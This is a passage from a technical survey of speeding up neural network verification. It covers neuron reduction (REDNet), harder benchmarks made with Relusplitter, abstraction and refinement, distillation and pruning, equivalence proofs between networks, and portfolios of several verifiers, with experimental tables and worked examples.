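Zhong and colleagues tested REDNet on 359 local robustness problems, about 30 for each of the twelve networks. They left out properties that they knew to be false, because they wanted to speed up difficult proofs. The networks classify handwritten digits or small photographs. Six of them show the range of results:

| Network | ReLUs before | Average after | Reduction factor | α,β-CROWN speedup |
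|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1,536 | 992 | 1.55 | 1.12 |
| Small residual, photographs | 14,436 | 7,607 | 1.9 | 1.27 |
| Small convolutional, photographs | 6,244 | 567 | 11.0 | 1.14 |
| Residual, digits (M_SkipNet) | 71,650 | 7,019 | 10.2 | 1.73 |
| Medium residual, 100 classes | 55,460 | 2,395 | 23.2 | 2.46 |
| Large residual, 100 classes | 286,820 | 7,207 | 39.8 | 2.52 |

The average reduction factor was 10.6, but five of the twelve networks shrank by a factor of less than three. The reduction factor also doesn't fully predict the speedup. The small convolutional network and M_SkipNet shrank by similar factors, but verification sped up much more on M_SkipNet. The convolutional network was small to begin with, so there was probably less work to save.

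On the five networks with more than 40,000 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN ran 1.94 times as fast on average after REDNet shrank them, and the paper concludes that REDNet works best on large networks. But those five were also the only ones trained to resist adversarial examples, and such training can make more neurons stable. The experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

The results for the three verifiers were:

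| Verifier | Mean speedup | Range across networks | Proved on original networks | Proved on reduced networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1.52 | 1.12 to 2.52 | 335 of 359 | 346 of 359 |
| VeriNet | 1.65 | 1.11 to 3.30 | 81 of 237 | 102 of 237 |
| PRIMA | 1.99 | 0.81 to 5.27 | 61 of 359 | 98 of 359 |

Shrinking the networks let α,β-CROWN prove 11 of the 24 problems that had timed out after 300 seconds. The benefit was larger with a 10-second limit, when it proved 32.9% of the properties on the reduced networks, compared with 18.3% on the originals.

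PRIMA is an incomplete verifier that relaxes several ReLUs jointly. Much of its average speedup comes from two networks, on which it ran about five times as fast after they were shrunk. It gained less than 30% on each of the others. On one large convolutional network it took longer after the reduction, but it proved 14 properties instead of 5. PRIMA rules out the competing classes one at a time and stops at the first failure, so an attempt that rules out more classes takes longer.

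PRIMA probably gained more than the other tools because the time it takes to compute bounds can grow with the cube of a layer's width. Halving the width could therefore make that step eight times as fast. α,β-CROWN expresses bounds on the outputs in terms of earlier layers. A smaller network shortens these expressions but doesn't reduce their number.

### Networks that verifiers could not read before

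Much of VeriNet's apparent gain came from compatibility. It could not read two of the convolutional digit networks, but it could read REDNet's versions of them and proved 18 properties on those. On the six networks it could already read, the total rose only from 81 to 84.

PRIMA crashed on the original M_SkipNet but could process the reduced version, where it proved 1 of 31 properties. It could read the two large 100-class networks without reduction but timed out on all 48 of their properties. After reduction, it proved 21 of them.

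Zhong and colleagues also tried one property per network with Debona, nnenum, PeregriNN and Venus, which accept few kinds of architecture. They report that these tools could read more of the benchmarks after reduction. Venus still rejected the reduced M_SkipNet because it doesn't support networks that end in a ReLU.

### The cost of dense matrices

To get this uniform structure, REDNet replaces convolutions, which store a layer very compactly, with full matrices. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, a layer with 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels needs only 864 weights. The equivalent matrix connects 3,072 inputs to 32,768 neurons and has about 100 million entries, nearly all of them zero. At four bytes each, they take up 400 megabytes.

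Removing neurons also removes rows from this matrix. If 1,000 neurons remain, the matrix shrinks to about 3 million entries, or 12 megabytes. That is manageable, but the matrix still has thousands of times more entries than the original 864 weights. For the first layer of VGG-16, the full matrix would take 1.9 terabytes, so a program would have to avoid storing the whole matrix.

Losing the convolutional structure also slows verification. Graphics cards process convolutions quickly, and some verifiers use the zeros in these layers to save memory. The merged neurons add more zeros because each feeds only one neuron in the next layer. For PRIMA, Zhong and colleagues stored only the nonzero entries. A verifier that already handles convolutions well may therefore gain less from REDNet than the reduction factor suggests.

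### Relusplitter and harder versions of the same network

If removing stable neurons makes verification somewhat faster, how much slower does it get when stable neurons become unstable? *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents Relusplitter, a tool that makes stable neurons unstable in order to turn easy test problems into hard ones without changing the correct answer.

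In their example, x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1). Its input lies between 3 and 7, so it's always active. Relusplitter picks a number inside that range, such as 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three others:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)

b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)

m = ReLU(a − b + 4.5).

Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) is always t, the difference a − b equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, so m equals the original value. For instance, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, a is 0, b is 0.5 and m is 4, the same as before. Unlike REDNet's reduction, this replacement is exact for every input.

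But a and b are both unstable, and the example network already had two unstable neurons, so the number of on/off patterns rises from 4 to 16. Only 8 are possible because a and b are never on together, but a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately doesn't account for this.

REDNet could not undo the change, because it removes only stable neurons. A program that searched for pairs of neurons with opposite weights could in principle restore the original neuron.

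Li and Nguyen started with problems that verifiers could solve quickly. For each one they made a Relusplitter version and a control version with the same number of added neurons, none of which were meant to introduce new instability. On 41 problems about fully connected digit networks, the verifiers needed the following extra time, as a percentage of the time for the original problem:

| Verifier | Control, mean | Relusplitter, mean | Relusplitter, median |
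|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7% | 1,161% | 10% |
| NeuralSAT | 11% | 539% | 29% |
| nnenum | 58% | 649% | 373% |
| Marabou | −23% | 559% | 72% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few problems became extremely slow, while many others were so easy that loading the software took most of the time, with or without the extra neurons. Some problems became practically unsolvable. On convolutional and residual networks, α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT timed out on 55 Relusplitter versions, and only 7 of these were solved within 20 minutes.

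The control versions help explain REDNet's modest speedups. In ten of the twelve combinations of verifier and benchmark, they took at most 25% longer than the originals on average. Extra stable neurons therefore seem to slow most verifiers only slightly, at least in the numbers added here. The one large exception was α,β-CROWN on residual networks, which took about four times as long on the controls and timed out on some, even though it solved both the original and the Relusplitter version quickly. Li and Nguyen could not explain this, but it shows that small changes in structure can affect a verifier's search unexpectedly.

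The best tools now handle these networks well. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in the 2026 Relusplitter benchmark, which mixes original and altered networks. NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94. SuperSimple, which computes linear bounds but never splits a problem into cases, found all 24 counterexamples but proved only 28 of the 96 true properties. α,β-CROWN did worse in 2025, but the benchmark has since changed, which may explain part of the improvement.

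### What verifiers already do with stable neurons

Current verifiers already get much of the benefit of removing stable neurons. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) notes that leading tools based on SMT, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound split only on unstable neurons. These tools treat stable ReLUs as linear, which *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves is sound. They can repeat this after each split, when more neurons become stable, whereas REDNet runs only once, before the search begins.

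Some programs also delete neurons that always output zero. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls this "popular preprocessing" and uses α-CROWN to find such neurons. It adds that finding all of them would be almost as hard as solving the original problem.

Merging always-active neurons seems to be less common. None of the thirteen tool descriptions in the 2026 competition report mentions it, although such short descriptions could easily omit it. REDNet's speedups were in addition to those from the verifiers' own methods at the time, since α,β-CROWN already split only on unstable neurons. But the tests used 2023 versions of the verifiers, so they don't show how much REDNet would speed up a current one.

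Other recent methods remove more neurons but can change the network's outputs. For example, *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) removes neurons that are almost always off, as well as those that are always off.

### Fewer case distinctions for unstable neurons

An exact method can also reduce the work that unstable neurons cause. Xu and colleagues show that about half of the 0-or-1 switches that mixed-integer programming uses for the last hidden layer are unnecessary.

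Suppose a verifier wants the smallest possible value of

m = 3·ReLU(z₁) − 2·ReLU(z₂).

The first ReLU can be replaced with a variable a₁ that must satisfy a₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ ≥ z₁. These constraints allow a₁ to be too large, but a larger a₁ only increases m, so minimizing m gives a₁ its smallest permitted value. That value is ReLU(z₁), so the first ReLU needs no switch. The second ReLU still needs one because its weight is negative, and without a switch the solver would make its variable as large as possible.

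If the last hidden layer has 20 unstable neurons, half with positive weights and half with negative ones, the trick leaves 10 switches and reduces the number of on/off combinations from about a million to 1,024. It doesn't work directly in earlier layers, where one neuron can affect many later ones in both directions. Xu and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no complete method of this kind can reduce the number of switches in those layers.

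Their verifier, LayerABS, partly gets around this by processing the network one layer at a time and treating each layer as the last when computing bounds. This gives tighter bounds, which make more neurons stable in later layers. The new encoding alone cut the time of standard mixed-integer programming by up to 34.4%. LayerABS took up to 66.7% less time than β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method in α,β-CROWN, but LayerABS also uses abstraction, so the encoding accounts for only part of that gain.

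## What does a proof about an approximate, simpler network say about the original?

REDNet's reduced networks match the original exactly on the region a property covers, so every verdict about one holds for the other. A network can shrink much further if the match only has to be approximate. How far a proof about the smaller network then applies to the original depends on how the smaller network was built and on what can be proved about the difference between the two.

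An abstraction is a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If all of its outputs satisfy the property, so do all of the original's. But the abstraction also produces some outputs that the original never does, so a counterexample may be spurious, meaning it breaks the property only in the smaller network.

Distillation trains a new network to imitate the original, and pruning deletes parts that seem unimportant and usually retrains the rest. Neither guarantees that a proof about the new network holds for the original, so the new network must be the one that runs in the car or the drone. A proof does carry over if someone also proves a limit on how far the two networks' outputs can differ, and the proven property holds with enough margin to cover that difference.

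| Simpler network | Does a proof carry over? | Does a counterexample carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact on the region (REDNet) | yes | yes |
| Abstraction | yes | not always |
| Distilled or pruned | no | not always |
| Proved to differ by at most δ | if the margin is large enough | if the violation is large enough |

Counterexamples are the smaller worry, because they are easy to check on the original network.

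### How much margin is enough

Let f be the original classifier and g the simpler one. Suppose we have proved that each score differs by at most δ between the two, for every input in the region. Suppose also that g gives class 1 its highest score, and let class 2 be any other class. Then

f₁(x) ≥ g₁(x) − δ and f₂(x) ≤ g₂(x) + δ.

Subtracting gives

f₁(x) − f₂(x) ≥ g₁(x) − g₂(x) − 2δ.

Each score from the original network f is within δ of the matching score from the simpler network g. If g scores class 1 more than 2δ above every other class, f also scores class 1 highest. For example, with δ = 0.5, if g scores an image 4 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog", f scores it at least 3.5 for "cat" and at most 3 for "dog", so f also picks "cat". If g instead gives "dog" 3.2, f could score "cat" as low as 3.5 and "dog" as high as 3.7, so the proof about g no longer shows that f picks "cat".

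To use this, a user asks the verifier to prove a stricter property of g, that class 1 leads by more than 2δ throughout the region. Similarly, if a counterexample for g puts the wrong class ahead by more than 2δ, f also puts that class ahead on the same input. For a property with a single output, such as y ≤ 10, it's enough to prove that g never exceeds 10 − δ.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If f always scores every class 10 points higher than g, then δ is 10 and the condition is almost useless, even though the two networks always choose the same class. Bounding the difference between the leads f₁ − f₂ and g₁ − g₂ avoids this problem. The limit δ must also hold for every input in the region, so a small average error on test images is not enough.

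### Merging neurons that push the output the same way

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build abstractions by merging neurons so that the output can only go up. Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

Raising either neuron raises y. The merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights on each input, 2 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, and the sum of the two output weights:

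y′ = 5·ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂).

Because the inputs are never negative, the merged neuron is at least as large as either of the old ones, so y′ is never below y. The maximum of y is 8 and the maximum of y′ is 10. The network with the merged neuron is therefore enough to prove that y ≤ 12, but not that y ≤ 9. For the tighter bound, a verifier would report x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 as a counterexample, which is spurious because the original network outputs 8 there.

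In most networks, a neuron raises the output along some paths and lowers it along others, so neither the larger nor the smaller weight is always safe. The tool therefore first splits each neuron into as many as four copies that each push the output in only one direction. This leaves the network's output unchanged but can make the network four times as large, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons can grow to 1,200. Merging can then reduce each layer to at most four neurons.

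The rest is a loop:

1. Give the merged network to an ordinary verifier. If it proves the property, stop, because the property also holds for the original.
2. If it returns a counterexample, run the original on it. If the original fails too, the property is false.
3. Otherwise undo a merge that contributed heavily to the false alarm, and go back to step 1.

The loop always ends if each run of the verifier ends, because in the worst case the loop undoes every merge. The general technique is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), and researchers had long used it to verify software and hardware.

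Elboher and colleagues combined the loop with Marabou and compared it with Marabou alone, with a limit of 20 hours per problem:

| ACAS Xu problems | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with abstraction | Median time alone | Median time with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (two properties of 45 networks) | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 (local robustness) | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

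Among problems that both versions solved, abstraction cut the median run time on the first set from almost 18 hours to 17 minutes, and it was usually far faster on the robustness problems. But it solved 88 fewer robustness problems, probably because some properties needed so many rounds of refinement that abstraction no longer saved time.

Network size doesn't fully explain the gains. On the robustness problems, the final merged networks averaged 104 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the originals. On the other set, they averaged 385, more than the originals, but were still much faster to verify. Contrary to the team's expectation, merging as far as possible and then refining was almost always faster than stopping early, before the abstraction became too coarse.

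*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that several later tools use the same approach. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) reports a version that ran 11.6 to 26.6 times as fast as the original tool and sped up Marabou and Planet. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combined abstraction with proof production. The speedups are measured against Marabou and Planet, so it's unclear how much abstraction would help a GPU-based verifier like α,β-CROWN, which already solves the whole ACAS Xu benchmark.

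### Merging neurons that barely change

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, merge neurons whose values hardly vary over the input region. Sigmoid neurons often behave this way because the function flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose that two such neurons stay within [0.98, 1] and [0.96, 1], and that a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Together they contribute

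2·[0.98, 1] − [0.96, 1] = [0.96, 1.04].

The tool deletes both neurons and adds the interval from 0.96 to 1.04 to the next neuron's constant. Their true contribution always lies in that interval, so a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original. The method works for any activation function that acts on one value at a time, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

As with REDNet, the smaller network is valid only for the chosen input region. It stays valid for every part of that region, so branch and bound can keep using it after splitting the inputs. Another verifier can also use the smaller network if it treats each uncertain constant as an extra input.

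A tolerance determines how much a neuron may vary and still count as nearly constant. On a sigmoid network for handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.005, Ladner and Althoff found this trade-off:

| Tolerance | Neurons left | Images still proved, as a share of those proved on the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% |

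In its automatic mode, the tool starts with a very small network and restores neurons whenever the proof fails, going back to the full original if necessary. On three networks for small photographs, it kept about 10% of the neurons on average. Convolutional networks shrink well because neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, so the neurons that process them are similar too. Merging similar input pixels as well reduced the average time on one digit network from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

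ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs and no neighbouring pixels, shrank less. On one property, 61% of the neurons remained and the time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds.

Such reductions are difficult because their error bounds must be guaranteed. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons that have similar values on sample data. According to Ladner and Althoff, this can shrink networks a great deal without proven bounds, but 80 to 90% of the neurons remain when the bounds must be proved. They also describe a tool that could reduce the ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons in total. The tool was sound, but its output ranges extended up to 10¹⁷ on either side, so it could not prove any useful property.

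### Training a simpler network to imitate the original

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents R4V, a tool that gives users much more freedom to change a network but doesn't guarantee that a proof about the new network holds for the original. The user can drop layers, scale them down or remove skip connections, and R4V then trains the new architecture to reproduce the original's outputs.

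The approach was tested on DAVE-2, a steering network with 82,669 neurons, and DroNet, a drone controller with more than 475,000. The properties for DAVE-2 required the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the correct angle when the pixels of a camera image changed slightly.

| Network and verifier | Original network | Simplified network |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, Neurify | 10 unknown, 20,318 s each | 10 proved, 2,449 s each |
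| DAVE-2, Reluplex | could not read it | 10 proved, under a minute each |
| DroNet, ERAN | could not read it | 8 of 20 proved, about 10 minutes each |
| DroNet, Planet | 20 ran out of time or memory | 3 of 20 settled |

The paper counts the other 12 ERAN results as refuted properties, but "unknown" would probably be a better label. The team only checked whether ERAN's output bounds stayed within the permitted range, and bounds alone can't refute a property.

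Training the new network took about 11 hours on average, longer than the 5.6 hours Neurify ran on the original network for a single DAVE-2 property. For all ten properties, training and verification together took about 18 hours, while Neurify ran for 56 hours on the original and produced no answers.

A more serious problem is that simplifying a network changes its behaviour. To make DAVE-2 readable for Reluplex, the team removed all five convolutional layers, which process images. The resulting network had a mean squared error of 0.062 relative to the original. If the angles are in radians, the typical difference is about 14 degrees, which is more than the properties allowed. For Planet, they shrank DroNet's input from 200 by 200 pixels to 10 by 10. With only 100 pixels of input, DroNet is a different system, and Planet still failed on 17 of the 20 properties.

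Shriver and colleagues also looked for better compromises, with a relative error below 0.01 and an answer to every property within three hours. Three of the 16 simplified versions of DAVE-2 qualified. One of these dropped just two fully connected layers. It had only 1.5% fewer neurons than the original and an error of 0.003, yet Neurify proved all ten properties in just under three hours each. In this case at least, removing depth helped far more than one would expect from the small drop in neurons, which fits with how bounds loosen from layer to layer.

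None of these proofs applies to the original DAVE-2 or DroNet. They are useful to a developer who is willing to put the simplified network in the vehicle, because they are full proofs about that network.

### Pruning

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether pruning makes verification easier. They trained small networks on images of digits and clothing, removed whole neurons or individual weights, and retrained what was left. Each verifier had 600 seconds per problem. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1, which is large for this field.

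For the smaller of their digit networks, the heaviest pruning gave these results:

| | Original | 90% of weights removed | About three quarters of neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 112 | 112 | 27 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| Robustness score under a simple attack | 0.322 | 0.346 | 0.170 |
| Solved by Marabou (of 19) | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Solved by MIPVerify (of 20) | 0 | 5 | 16 |
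| Solved by ERAN (of 20) | 0 | 14 | 20 |

Removing neurons helped more because most of these verifiers' work is handling neurons' on/off cases, and removing a neuron eliminates its cases. Removing weights mainly reduces the arithmetic. When ERAN ran without its exact solver and only computed bounds, weight pruning was more effective, reducing the time from 2.12 to 0.23 seconds, compared with 0.40 for neuron pruning.

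The pruned network that was easiest to verify was also much easier to attack. "Solved" includes counterexamples, so a high count in the table doesn't mean the network is safe. Lighter pruning preserved accuracy and robustness better but helped the verifiers less. When half of the 224 hidden neurons in one network were removed, ERAN solved one problem and the other two verifiers solved none.

Sparse networks also caused numerical problems. On some of them, MIPVerify returned "not a number" and Marabou immediately returned "unsat". An "unsat" answer normally counts as a proof, so a user who ran only Marabou might have believed it. The team suspected rounding problems and treated these runs as timeouts.

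### Proving that two networks are close

Engineers often compress networks for reasons other than verification, such as fitting them onto a small chip. They may have tested the original for months and want to know that the compressed version still behaves the same way, which they can try to prove with equivalence verification.

*Formal Verification of Industrial Software and Neural Networks* (Kleine Büning, 2022) defines several kinds of equivalence. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in a region, which is the kind of bound the 2δ condition needs. They are top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same class. A looser version requires only that the original's choice be among the new network's k highest-scoring classes.

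When a developer simplifies a network in several steps, the limits on how much each step can change the outputs add up. If pruning the network and then rounding its weights each change the outputs by up to 0.1, the final network's outputs may differ from the original's by up to 0.2.

One way to prove ε-equivalence is to write both networks as a single mixed-integer program with shared inputs and maximise the difference between their outputs. In the worst case, this is as hard as ordinary verification. To see why, suppose we want to know whether a network N ever exceeds a limit t. Build a second network

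M(x) = N(x) + ReLU(N(x) − t + δ).

The two networks differ by more than δ exactly when N(x) is greater than t. So a fast method that always decided whether two networks are close would also verify N quickly. Kleine Büning gives a general proof along these lines, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves the same hardness for top-1 equivalence.

Two similar networks can be much easier to compare than to analyse separately. Suppose the original computes ReLU(x) and the compressed version computes ReLU(0.9x), for x between −1 and 1. Bounding the outputs separately gives [0, 1] and [0, 0.9], which only shows that their difference lies between −0.9 and 1. But the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by at most 0.1, and a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1.

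The same reasoning works layer by layer. If u and v are the values that reach a layer in the two networks, and W₁ and W₂ are its weights, then

W₁u − W₂v = W₁(u − v) + (W₁ − W₂)v.

The new difference depends on the difference so far and the change in weights. If both are small, the new difference stays small, even where the bounds on each network's own outputs are loose.

Teuber and colleagues built the tool VeryDiff on this idea. It follows both networks and their difference through the layers at the same time, and splits the input region if the bounds are too loose. For ε-equivalence, its median speedup over other tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, it was more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN.

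Tracking the difference didn't help with top-1 equivalence. Where the original network is almost undecided between two classes, even a tiny difference can change the top class, so a very tight bound on the difference still can't prove that the networks agree there. VeryDiff therefore also supports a weaker property, which requires the networks to agree only where the original is confident.

Confidence here means the proportion that softmax assigns to the winning class. If it is at least p, then all the other classes share at most 1 − p, and the winner's score must lead each of theirs by at least

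ln(p / (1 − p)).

At 90% confidence, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. By the 2δ condition, the compressed network must then choose the same class if every score changes by less than 1.09. VeryDiff certified 327% more queries than α,β-CROWN for this property. The guarantee can cover much larger input regions than a small box around one image, but it excludes every input on which the original network's confidence is below 90%.

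Researchers have since extended this approach. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) compares one network's outputs on two slightly different inputs to prove robustness across the whole input space. Earlier tools for that problem handled about 15 ReLUs, while the paper's method handles layers of 500, or six layers of 50. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies branch and bound to properties that relate several runs or networks. *SimCert* (2026) gives a probabilistic certificate that a compressed network behaves like the original, which is weaker than a proof.

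Another option is to reuse parts of the original's proof. Suppose a verifier has shown that no counterexample to the original can have neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a tool that checks whether such combinations are still ruled out in the compressed network and, if so, skips them. Most were still ruled out when the compression only rounded the weights. Pruning changed the neurons' behaviour more, so the search took more computation.

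### Does proving closeness cost less than verifying the original?

Verifying a large network through a smaller one takes two proofs, one that the networks are close and one that the smaller network has the property with enough margin to cover the difference. A much simpler network is easier to verify, but it usually differs more from the original, which raises δ and the margin required. Difference tracking also loses its advantage when the networks' weights have little in common. VeryDiff compares networks with the same number of layers, so it doesn't apply directly to R4V's networks with dropped layers.

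The speedups reported for VeryDiff compare different ways of proving closeness, so they also don't show whether proving closeness is faster than verifying the original network directly. For a single property, using a second network seems unlikely to save time unless the two networks are very similar. It looks more promising for verifying many properties over the same region, because one proof of closeness can be reused for all of them. Kleine Büning mentions this as a possible use.

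Equivalence proofs are probably most useful in the other direction, for showing that a compressed network behaves like a trusted original. If the desired property can be written down, a user can verify it directly on the compressed network, which is smaller. For a task that nobody can define mathematically, such as recognising pedestrians, a verifier can still check that the compressed network chooses the same class as the original wherever the original is at least 90% confident.

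## How can several verifiers work on the same problem?

A user can apply several verifiers to the same problem instead of changing the network. The simplest way is to start them all at once and take the first answer. Users can also run the tools in turn or predict which one will be fastest. Developers can let tools pass results to one another or build several methods into one program. In published tests, running complete tools side by side has saved time but solved few problems that the best tool could not solve alone.

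Beyer and Wehrheim (2019), in *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification*, classify such combinations for ordinary software, and their categories also fit neural network verifiers. The table orders them by how much the tools share:

| Combination | What the tools share | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel portfolio | only the problem | the slower tools' work is lost |
| Schedule, or sequential portfolio | the problem and one time limit | tools that fail early on use up time |
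| Selection | the problem and a prediction of each tool's speed | a wrong prediction can lose the answer |
| Cooperation | intermediate results | the tools need a common format |
| Integration | data inside one program | developers have to rewrite the methods |

### Portfolio arithmetic

Suppose verifiers A and B each have a limit of 100 seconds per problem, and a failed attempt uses all of it. A dash marks a failure:

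| Problem | A alone | B alone | Both in parallel | B for 10 s, then A for 90 s | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 80 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 90 | – | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 | – | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Problems solved | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Seconds of waiting | 195 | 190 | 105 | 125 | 105 |
| Seconds of machine time | 195 | 190 | 210 | 125 | 105 |

The parallel portfolio solves all three problems and almost halves the waiting time, but it uses more machine time than either tool alone. A perfect selector, which matches the virtual best, gets the same answers in half the machine time.

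The schedule also solves every problem on one machine, but the times only just fit. If B had 9 seconds instead of 10, problem 3 would go unsolved. If A ran first for 10 seconds and B had the other 90, problem 2 would go unsolved.

The parallel figures are for tools that each have their own machine. If A and B shared one machine and each ran half as fast, A would need 180 seconds for problem 2 and exceed the time limit. The portfolio would then take 130 seconds and solve only two problems, no more than either tool alone.

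### Several settings of one verifier

A portfolio can also consist of copies of one tool with different settings. König tried this with MIPVerify and Venus, two verifiers that pass their problems to the mixed-integer solver Gurobi. The same settings could be 500 times as fast as the default on one problem and time out on another that the default solved. No single choice of settings significantly improved average performance.

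König therefore used a search program called SMAC to explore 62 of Gurobi's settings, and a method called Hydra to build a portfolio of up to four combinations of settings that complement each other. A candidate improves its Hydra score only on problems where it beats the existing portfolio. Suppose the portfolio solves two problems in 10 and 100 seconds, and a candidate needs 500 and 5. The candidate is slow on its own, averaging 252.5 seconds, but running it alongside the portfolio would bring the times down to 10 and 5. Hydra therefore scores it at the average of those times, 7.5 seconds, and adds it.

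To keep the comparison fair, König gave each setup the same total processor time. MIPVerify's default could use one core for 38,400 seconds, for example, while a portfolio of four could use four cores for 9,600 seconds each. The score is the average processor time in seconds over the problems that at least one setup solved, with a timeout counted as ten times the limit:

| Verifier and problems | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, portfolio | Score, default | Score, portfolio |
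|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, robust digit network | 17.66% | 14.96% | 20,117 | 8,478 |
| MIPVerify, second digit network | 1.57% | 1.38% | 2,969 | 1,844 |
| Venus, robust digit network | 9.76% | 6.10% | 6,534 | 636 |
| Venus, second digit network | 1.63% | 0.58% | 1,975 | 272 |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | 1.75% | 1.17% | 1,314 | 443 |

König reports a 4.7-fold improvement for MIPVerify on the robust network when the portfolio is compared with Gurobi's default on 32 cores. But with the same processor time, the default did better on one core than on 32, and the portfolio's improvement over the single-core default is 2.4-fold.

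The scores also make the time savings look larger than they were. On the robust network, MIPVerify's single-core default timed out on 378 problems where the portfolio did not. Because of the tenfold penalty, these timeouts account for about 17,000 of the default's 20,117 seconds. On ACAS Xu, the portfolio solved just one problem that the default did not, and that problem accounts for nearly all of the threefold improvement. The portfolios therefore helped mainly by solving more problems with the same budget.

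Building each portfolio took 192 hours of search plus validation time, so it makes sense only for someone with many similar problems. König also acknowledges that tuning can't make a verifier handle networks far beyond its usual range.

### Auto-Verify and portfolios of different tools

*Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) extended this idea to different verifiers. It is a Python package that installs four verifiers (α,β-CROWN, nnenum, Oval-BaB and VeriNet), runs them through a common interface and can use Hydra to build a portfolio. The verifiers in each portfolio shared one computer with 32 processor cores and two graphics cards, while each verifier tested alone had the whole computer, so the results already include the effect of splitting the hardware.

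α,β-CROWN was the best single tool on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN alone | Portfolio, default settings | Portfolio, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2,500 | 55,210 s, 99 unsolved | 36,929 s, 92 unsolved | 40,024 s, 104 unsolved |
| Photographs | 3,300 | 168,240 s, 482 unsolved | 152,958 s, 430 unsolved | 265,894 s, 808 unsolved |
| Lattice networks | 32 | 6,213 s, 10 unsolved | 6,188 s, 10 unsolved | 6,169 s, 10 unsolved |

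With default settings, the portfolio was 1.5 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on the digits and 1.1 times as fast on the photographs. There was practically no difference on the lattice networks. The portfolio solved 7 more digit problems and 52 more photograph problems.

On the digit problems, much of the portfolio's gain may come from shorter startup time. The portfolio cut both the mean and median time per problem by about 7 seconds, with the median falling from 9.4 to 2.5 seconds. The processor-based nnenum finished first on 90% of the problems the portfolio solved. α,β-CROWN took about six seconds to start in the 2025 competition, so a tool that starts quickly can finish first on many easy problems.

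Crashes mattered more on the photographs. nnenum failed with an error on 82% of these problems, VeriNet on 22% and α,β-CROWN on 9%, while Oval-BaB never did. A portfolio can protect a user from one tool's crashes only if another tool in it can handle the network. Errors still stopped the default portfolio on 13% of the problems, and these were nearly all of the 430 it left unsolved.

Tuning made the portfolio worse on both large benchmarks. Spek attributes this to long running times, large differences between problems and unreliable tools. In a test on the digit networks, α,β-CROWN failed with an error 30% of the time when given random settings. Hydra also had only 24 hours per portfolio, an eighth of the search time König allowed.

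Cotino (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of complementary NNENUM portfolios for neural network verification*, later found a bug in Auto-Verify that made it run every tool with default settings instead of the tuned ones. It's unclear whether this affected Spek's tuned portfolios. Cotino fixed the bug and built portfolios of one to three tuned copies of nnenum for digit networks. These portfolios averaged 78 to 84 seconds per problem and timed out on 320 to 389 problems, compared with 47 seconds and 143 timeouts for the default nnenum.

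Even a single tuned copy of nnenum did worse than the default, including on the problems used to tune it. This suggests that the tuning process was faulty, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether well-tuned copies could complement each other.

### Schedules and staged runs

Software verifiers have long used schedules. Beyer and Wehrheim describe how CPAchecker won the 2013 software verification competition by running one kind of analysis for up to 100 seconds and then switching to another. Microsoft's tool chain for checking device drivers ran a verifier called Corral for up to 1,400 seconds before starting a second one, Yogi.

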